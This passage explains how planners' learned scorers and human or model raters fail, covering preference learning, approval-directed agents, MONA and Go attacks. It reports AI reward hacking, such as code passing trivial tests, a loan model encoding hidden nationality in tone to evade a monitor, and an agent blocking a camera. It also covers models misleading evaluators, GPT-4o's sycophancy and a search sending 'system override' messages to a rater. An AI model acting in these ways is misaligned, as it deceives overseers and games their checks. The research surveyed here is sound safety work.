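The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. Defending against one fixed attack also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a more efficient way to find varied attacks might eventually lead to a full defence.

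KataGo's update log lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. The May 2024 network appears to be the most recent one with published attack results, so it is unclear whether the newer ones have the same weakness.

A household-task planner's own search can find its scorer's mistakes, even though there is usually no opponent looking for them, because searching for high scores favors plans that the scorer overrates.

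### Learning from comparisons

Every game of Go has a winner, which the value network can learn to predict. Article summaries and robot gaits have no such outcome, but people can often say which of two summaries or two gaits they prefer, and a scorer can learn from many such comparisons.

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every item a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference in scores:

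$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Solving for the difference gives $s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so if people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the scores differ by $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

In a reward model, a neural network computes the scores. Training looks for the network that makes the observed choices most probable, by minimising

$$L = -\sum \ln P(\text{preferred item} \succ \text{other item})$$

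over all the labelled pairs. If the network gives A a 75% chance of beating B and the labeller does choose A, the pair adds 0.29 to the loss. If the labeller chooses B, it adds 1.39. The push on the score gap is proportional to one minus the probability of the choice the labeller made, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

Now suppose people also prefer B to C 75% of the time. The gap between B and C is another 1.10, so the gap between A and C is 2.20. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A to C 90% of the time. It can make this prediction without any comparisons of A with C, which is useful when there are too many pairs to label.

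The prediction assumes more than transitivity. If people preferred A to C only 80% of the time, their preferences would still be transitive, but no scores would fit all three percentages. If they preferred C to A, the preferences would form a cycle and the model would fail badly. When all three preferences in the cycle are 75% and each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so readers can't tell from the scores that the labels formed a cycle.

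In Go, an attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. Ratings that give each player a single strength score cannot reproduce all three results.

Most current reward models build on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which applied learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its steps. Developers later used comparisons of whole responses to fine-tune language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT.

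### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best plan. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe three ways this can happen when a clip's score is the sum of its step rewards.

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. But it can change which plan is best when plans differ in length. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it arrives. A 5-step route scores −5 and a 10-step route scores −10, so the shorter route is better. If 2 is added to every step, the routes score +5 and +10, so the longer route is better, and the van can score even higher by never arriving. Labels from comparisons of equal-length clips fit both sets of rewards equally well. Knox and colleagues ran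 into this problem in their experiments, and they suggest it may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often made all episodes the same length. Bakshi and Bose's planner avoids the problem in a similar way, by adding up exactly 20 scores for every proposal.

Perfectly reliable labels cause a different problem, because they show the order of outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, a safe action might earn 0 while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, when it is worth 0.5 on average, and worse if the prize is 9, when it is worth −0.5. People who compare the outcomes without making mistakes will rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss in both cases, so their labels will be identical. The model learns the sizes of the gaps from how often people disagree or change their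 minds. Ordinal scores had the same limit in the discussion of expected utility, where the remedy was to ask about gambles.

Even with noisy labels, the gap between two scores is hard to interpret because it depends on both the difference in quality and the reliability of the labellers. A gap of 1.10 could mean a large difference judged carelessly or a small one judged carefully.

Finally, comparisons of single steps don't reveal the discount factor. An agent choosing between 1 point now and 1.5 points five steps later should take the 1 point if the discount factor is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 0.89. At 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.16, so the agent should wait. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications treat a whole response as a single step, so their comparisons don't reveal the discount factor either.

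### Whether people compare sums of rewards

Knox and colleagues also object that people don't judge a clip only by the rewards in it. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

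They propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total future reward that the best policy would earn from a state. Suppose a scrape costs 5 points and a crash costs 100. The speeding car starts in a safe state worth 0, loses nothing during the clip and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The escaping car starts in a state worth −5, because a scrape is the best it can manage. It loses 5 and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is 0. The preference formula stays the same, except that it uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed rewards.

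If people do compare clips by regret, their choices supply the missing information about constants and discounting, because both affect which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to recover the best policies.

To see how people choose, researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a simple game. A van moves around a grid, loses points for each step, and earns 50 points at its destination or loses 50 by hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the sum model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model's gain over the sum model is modest, raising the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice from about 54% to about 57%.

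With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model, but with 180 or more, both always did. All the human data came from one small game whose rewards the researchers had explained to the participants. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a field they don't know well. It also needs an estimate of $V^*$, which takes a lot of computation in a large task.

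The objection still applies to planners that add up learned step scores. If labellers marked a clip down because a crash was coming, a model that scores a clip as the sum of its steps will assign some of the penalty to the steps before the crash. A planner that also looks ahead to the crash may then count part of the harm twice.

### Scoring the steps of language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents. They choose an action, such as a click on a web page or a command in a text game, read the result and choose again. Often the only feedback is a score at the end of the task. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score the intermediate steps and used it to search for better sequences of actions.

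Their main version learns from outcomes, much like AlphaZero's value network. A language model with 8 billion parameters first imitates expert examples, then explores training tasks by tree search. To value a new state, it finishes the task several times from that state and averages the final scores, so four attempts scoring 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give a value of 0.5. A second language model learns to predict these values. This second model trained on three environments, which simulate online shopping, household chores and school science experiments.

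Xia and colleagues tested the reward model on nine sets of tasks, using the language model before it was trained to imitate experts. Without search, the agent averaged 52.7 points out of 100. When it made five complete attempts and the reward model picked the best, the average rose to 61.5. Beam search, which uses the scores during the task, reached 63.3. It considers 25 possible actions at each step and keeps the five that lead to the highest-scoring states.

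Two alternatives did worse in the best-of-five test. One derives step scores from a model trained only on final results, by comparing the probability that model gives each action with the probability the original model gives it. This method averaged 54.7. The other prompts an 8-billion-parameter language model to pick the best attempt. It scored 52.1, slightly worse than no search.

The methods that scored higher on average did worse on some sets of tasks. Picking the best of five attempts lowered the score on a set of planning puzzles from 37.7 to 33.3. Beam search beat best-of-five overall but did worse on four of the nine sets, including a maze task where it scored 72 and best-of-five scored 80.

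Xia and colleagues argue that training a reward model carries over to new tasks better than training the agent. Fine-tuning the agent on shopping lowered its score by 34 points on household chores and 44 on science experiments. A reward model trained only on shopping raised the scores on those tasks by 6 and 16 points. The full reward model, which had learned from attempts by the small language model, also raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 12.6 points.

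That last result is encouraging because the values describe what one agent can do. If a weak agent succeeds from some state once in ten attempts, the state gets a value of 0.1, even if a stronger agent would succeed every time. A planner using that value may avoid a good plan.

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for ordinary text generation, where each step adds one token. It trains a value model on completions from the original language model, uses it to steer the language model towards better text, and then retrains the value model on the steered text. As the steered model produces good completions more often, the estimates for the states that lead to them rise.

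Their system uses a separate value model for each aim, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and lets the user set the weights when the text is generated. The probability of each candidate token $a$ after the text so far, $x$, becomes

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_m \lambda_m Q_m(x, a)\Big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model, $Q_m$ is the estimated value for aim $m$, $\lambda_m$ is its weight and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the steering. With $\beta = 2$, a token whose weighted value is 0.5 higher than another's has its relative probability multiplied by $e$, about 2.7. Users can change the balance between aims without retraining anything. The weights only have a clear meaning if the value models share a scale, though. If helpfulness scores range over 10 points and harmlessness scores over 1, equal weights will let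 helpfulness decide most of the choices.

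## Human raters and the models that stand in for them

A reward model applies past human judgements to new plans. A planner could instead ask a person about each plan, or predict what the person would answer. People can notice problems that nobody thought to label in advance, but they also make mistakes that a planner can learn to exploit.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent guided only by a person's judgement of its actions. He called the person Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate everything, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings from the few actions he does rate.

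Arthur, the agent, relies on Hugh, the human rater, to foresee outcomes and has no score for them itself. Hugh rates one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, and it rejects a winning sacrifice that Hugh would mistake for a blunder. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

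Hugh's ratings need not come from any utility function. They rank the actions available in one situation, but they don't have to be consistent with his ratings in another. Suppose Hugh approves of Arthur swapping an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple. Arthur always has a best action but keeps trading in a circle, and no utility function over the three fruits would produce those choices. Hugh can also approve of an action for its own sake, such as asking before throwing something away.

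The sizes of the ratings still matter, because Arthur averages over the ratings Hugh might give. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Since a detour is only slightly worse than a safe crossing, Hugh could instead rate it 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, and Arthur would then take the detour.

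Christiano expected several benefits. Hugh has to judge only the next action, while a score for outcomes would have to be right about the whole future. Arthur will accept changes to its own design, or even a new overseer, if Hugh approves of them, so early mistakes need not be permanent. Mistakes should also be milder. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its designers. A person could also start with a weak agent and use its help to oversee a stronger one.

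Critics of the proposal pointed out that a thorough search would defeat it. If Arthur described every possible sequence of actions to a simulated Hugh, the top rating might go to a description that manipulated him into approving. Defenders reply that Hugh should rate single actions, and that he should be more capable than the process that proposes them. They concede that even a crude process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues against making approval an agent's aim at all.)

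### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to take the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected discounted reward later:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

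MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's rating in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards never affect what the agent learns about earlier actions. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that earns reward later, unless the set-up itself looks promising to the overseer.

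The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps to work. They tested it in three environments.

In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models trained on the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model wrote the tests.

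In the loan environment, a model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalties but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in its tone. It called a Welsh applicant's requested loan small relative to income, but called the same loan "still significant" for an English applicant with identical finances. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the application did not affect its results.

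The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. Delivering one box in 10 steps earns 0.9, but an agent that blocks the camera first can deliver two, which earns 1.7 if it takes 30 steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released. The agent with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

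The overseer in Camera Dropbox was unusually good because the researchers calculated its ratings from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended or exploitative behaviour. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent learned little, so the best run is weak evidence that a learned overseer would remain safe in full training.

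### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with another version of the loan task, in which a frozen model made the decision and the agent was rated on the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone.

They rank ways of producing the ratings by how much each one depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to approve only steps in a plan that they could carry out themselves. A less restrictive option is to approve any step they can see is useful, even if they couldn't finish the job. Overseers could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without explaining why, and the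 overseer would then reward the trick. At the far end is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer watches the whole task and rates each step by the final result.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good steps that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have rated it badly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Giving up such moves would bring no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. On a task with a faulty reward, though, a baffling step might be brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer often can't tell which.

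Designers can compromise by letting the agent optimise over several steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons helped the agent cope with noisy ratings, but horizons that were too long led it to block the camera. Even with very noisy ratings, an intermediate horizon gave good results without the agent blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those systems.

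MONA also does not prevent a single bad step that the overseer rates highly. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The method's success therefore depends on how well people can rate individual steps.

### Rating a plan before trying it

An overseer who rates a plan in advance has to guess how it will turn out. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how well people do this. They gave 126 people multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then followed one of the two, picked at random, with a calculator or search engine available. The researchers worked out which plan was more helpful from how accurately and quickly people answered, after adjusting for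 differences in skill.

People preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did about equally well with plans they had personally liked and disliked, so differences in taste don't explain the result. They tended to like short plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success.

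People did better with these plans than with none, so the participants were choosing between two usable plans. They would presumably have found it easier to reject a useless one. But a planner's best proposals are often close in quality, and these ratings were barely better than chance for choosing between such plans.

### Convincing wrong answers

Raters who are tired or short of time tend to rely on shortcuts, and training can teach a model to satisfy them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two small language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model against a reward model of people's judgements.

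One model answered questions about long stories and gave arguments for its answers. Evaluators could see the story and had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model built for the task and the other using a reward model built from users' general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

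| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking these programs than the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

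Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training mainly rewarded persuasive argument. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

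Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy fell to near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Other changes, such as the newer model, must therefore account for part of the difference. The original study's first author told them that the reward model's limited information was intentional.

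Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Its error rates still show how badly people can judge outputs of this kind, but they give little indication of how often normal training produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

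Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to say what its user wants to hear, is a single-step exploit, so MONA would not prevent it. The best-known case is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

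The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The evidence that the ratings contributed is therefore circumstantial, though people would plausibly give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. In a first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

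The problem also got through OpenAI's checks, partly because some of them relied on the same kind of approval. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

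### Persuasion

An agent can also change raters' minds by what it tells them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current language models are. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

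Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed mostly unable to spot the inaccurate claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side was making things up.

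When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later drop does little to protect a planner's overseer, because the planner acts on the rating it gets at the time. But these systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were giving opinions on public policy. An overseer checking a plan against known facts may be harder to sway.

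The results bear on the common suggestion that an agent should explain a proposed action before the overseer rates it. An explanation can reveal consequences that the overseer would have missed. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations in MONA but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

### Language models as raters

People can't read proposals fast enough for a planner that scores hundreds of them at every step, so developers often use language models as raters. The model may choose between two outputs, grade one output against a list of criteria, or act as a reward model and give a number. Developers can also use its judgements instead of people's in training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

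The simplest test of such a rater is how often it makes the same choice as people do. Raw agreement can be misleading, however, if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a model each approve 80% of plans. They would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of plans even if their judgements were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

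where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 80% of plans, kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also disagree with each other, so researchers often compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of a rater if the people are wrong. Balepur and colleagues also had GPT-4o and six reward models choose between the plans in their study. The table shows how often each kind of rater picked the plan people preferred and how often it picked the plan that helped them more.

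| Rater | Picked the preferred plan (maths / trivia) | Picked the more helpful plan (maths / trivia) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% / 68.7% | 58.7% / 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 53–67% / 60–66% | 51–60% / 51–53% |
| People | – | 52.0% / 55.7% |

GPT-4o matched people's preferences better than it predicted which plans would help them. The study had only 300 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. The researchers also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans. The plan that worked better for the agent also helped people more on 57.3% of the maths questions and 62.7% of the trivia questions. For trivia, this test was the best predictor in the study, though still not a good one.

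Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that a rater can match people closely and still be easy to exploit. Their automatic scorer, which checked whether a program passed two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. By the usual standard the scorer was nearly as good as a person, but the model trained on it wrote faulty programs that both the scorer and the evaluators accepted.

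Language models have some known biases as raters, including that the order of the options can affect their choice. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by showing GPT-4o each pair of plans in both orders and recording a tie unless it picked the same plan twice. This stops a planner from gaining by putting a particular plan first, but it doesn't remove a bias towards some feature of the plan itself.

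Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey several such features, including length, flattery, deferential formatting and an authoritative tone. These are usually easier to add to a plan than better reasoning. A bias can change direction with the task. Longer answers often score better in chat, but people in the planning study liked shorter plans. Either way, a planner's search will tend to keep whatever wording the rater favours.

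Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a model rater also passes on the blind spots of the model it is based on. If the same model writes and rates the plans, it may miss the same flaw both times. Because the rater reads the plan as text, the plan can also contain instructions to the rater. AlphaEvolve's search found this approach by itself in the puzzle with three guards, where it began sending messages that announced a system override.

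## How a score can fail to express consistent preferences

A planner's preferences are consistent if its scorer gives every outcome one fixed number and it picks the plan with the highest expected number. Because numbers have an order, the planner can compare any two gambles (completeness) and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). Continuity holds because some gamble between a better and a worse outcome matches the score of any outcome in between. For example, an outcome that scores 5 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 5/7 chance of a 7 and otherwise a 0. Independence holds because an expected score is a sum. If X scores more than Y, a 30% chance of X adds more to the total than a 30% chance of Y, whatever makes up the other 70%.

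Preferences can be consistent even when the score rewards the wrong outcome. Suppose a tidying robot's scorer gives 10 to a blank camera picture and 2 to a picture of a clean room. The robot will turn its camera to the wall every time, but its preferences still satisfy all four axioms.

A planner that searches hard against a faulty learned scorer can behave erratically and still have consistent preferences. It may choose plans that fit noise in the network. Such plans may well look senseless, and a small change in the situation may produce a completely different one. But a network with fixed weights is a fixed formula, so the agent is consistently pursuing whatever scores highly under that formula.

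A score can be inconsistent in five ways. The scorer may compare options only in pairs, it may respond to how someone describes an outcome, or it may change over time. The planner may combine several scores by a rule other than averaging. Or the score of a state may contradict the scores of the states it leads to.

### Pairwise judges and cycles

Suppose three raters rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Each rater is consistent, but majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

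A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three plans the same score, so the planner picks arbitrarily. A knockout does produce a winner, but it is always the plan that enters last. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. A planner that keeps its best plan so far, and replaces it whenever a new proposal beats it, is running this kind of knockout.

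Comparing every plan with one reference plan produces a proper ranking, but the ranking depends on the reference. If A is the reference, plan C wins two thirds of the votes and B wins one third, so the order is C, A, B. If B is the reference, the order is A, B, C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 language models by how often a judge model preferred their answers to those of a baseline model, and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

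If every ranking is equally likely, three raters ranking three plans will produce a Condorcet cycle with a probability of only 1/18. But in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, with three or more raters whose rankings are partly random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. They also proved that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

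That theorem assumes a good deal of disagreement, but nearly all real raters will reject a plan that would start a kitchen fire. A cycle among bad plans also does no harm if the planner would reject all of them anyway. A more troublesome result in the same paper is that, under these assumptions, it becomes unlikely that any option beats every other by a majority as the number of options grows. With three raters, the probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ options, so generating four times as many proposals about halves it.

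A planner might compare two plans on speed, cost and safety and prefer the one that wins on most of them. The measures then act as voters, and the resulting preferences can form a cycle in which plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used this rule to compare language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and found that cycles were widespread. Adding up the measures with fixed weights avoids cycles because it gives each plan a single number, but someone has to choose the weights.

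### General preference models and Nash learning

Another response to cycles is to replace scores with a general preference model, which takes two options and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. Its only built-in constraint is that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1, so it can represent the three raters' preferences exactly.

The planner still needs a way to choose. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed treating the choice as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, which may choose at random, and tries to produce the option that people prefer. The solution is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

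$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

If the policy always picks A, an opponent who picks C wins two thirds of the time. If it picks each plan a third of the time, its chance of beating A is $\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times \frac13 + \frac13 \times \frac23 = \frac12$, where the three terms cover the cases in which it picks A, B and C. The same holds against B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time. When both players use this policy, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone.

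Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. Suppose 30% of people hold the ranking ABC and 35% hold each of the other two. If every pair gets the same number of labels, a reward model scores C slightly above A and B, and a planner that maximises the score always picks C. If the ABC group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the planner switches to always picking A. The equilibrium shifts gradually, from 30% A, 40% B and 30% C to 36% A, 28% B and 36% C.

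Munos and colleagues train a language model this way by having it and an opponent each write a response. The reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the model's response to the opponent's. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before training. They tested the method on summarising text, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since applied the approach to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

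No utility function represents the equilibrium policy unless the agent is indifferent between all its options. With A, B and C available, the policy picks each equally often, but if B is removed, it always picks C over A. Random choice also causes problems for an agent that replans at every step. If it makes a new random choice each time, it may start plan A, switch to B and then switch to C. To avoid this, it would have to choose once and keep to the result.

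Nash learning can also disagree with expected score when preferences contain no cycles. In the earlier example, plan A gives a certain 5, while plan B gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 0. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer the 7 to the 5 about 88% of the time and the 0 to the 5 less than 1% of the time. B's outcome therefore wins about $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 53\%$ of comparisons. The equilibrium policy always picks B, although A has the higher expected score (5 against 4.2), because the win rate doesn't measure how badly a plan loses. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that the two approaches agree when people's preferences come from a utility function and actions have predictable results.

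There is a practical cost too. Scoring 256 proposals takes 256 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 32,640.

### Scores that depend on the description

A farm planner might describe the same irrigation schedule as one that "saves 90% of the crop" or one that "loses 10% of the crop". Suppose a rater gives the first description a 6 and the second a 4. If another schedule scores 5, the choice between the two schedules depends on the wording. A planner that generates both descriptions will keep the one with the higher score, so the effective score of an outcome is the highest score among the descriptions the planner has found so far.

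Each description has a number, so the rater's preferences over descriptions are complete and transitive. But they are not preferences over outcomes, which are what the designers want.

Wellman and Doyle found a similar problem with goals. They define a condition as a goal if meeting it is always at least as good as not meeting it when everything else stays the same. If you prefer to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather, and outcomes are described by the two facts "wearing a raincoat" and "in the rain", then wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because it makes dry outcomes worse. But you could replace "in the rain" with two other facts, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Putting on a raincoat in dry weather changes both of these facts, so the definition now compares only outcomes in the rain. Wearing a raincoat therefore counts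 as a goal, although your preferences have not changed. Wellman and Doyle's remedy is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

Language-model raters depend on wording in less orderly ways. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested how well three models predict which of two long answers people preferred. Small spelling changes that left the answers readable lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10%, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it by about 3%. The researchers chose these changes to fool a different, smaller model, so changes aimed at GPT-4o might lower its accuracy more.

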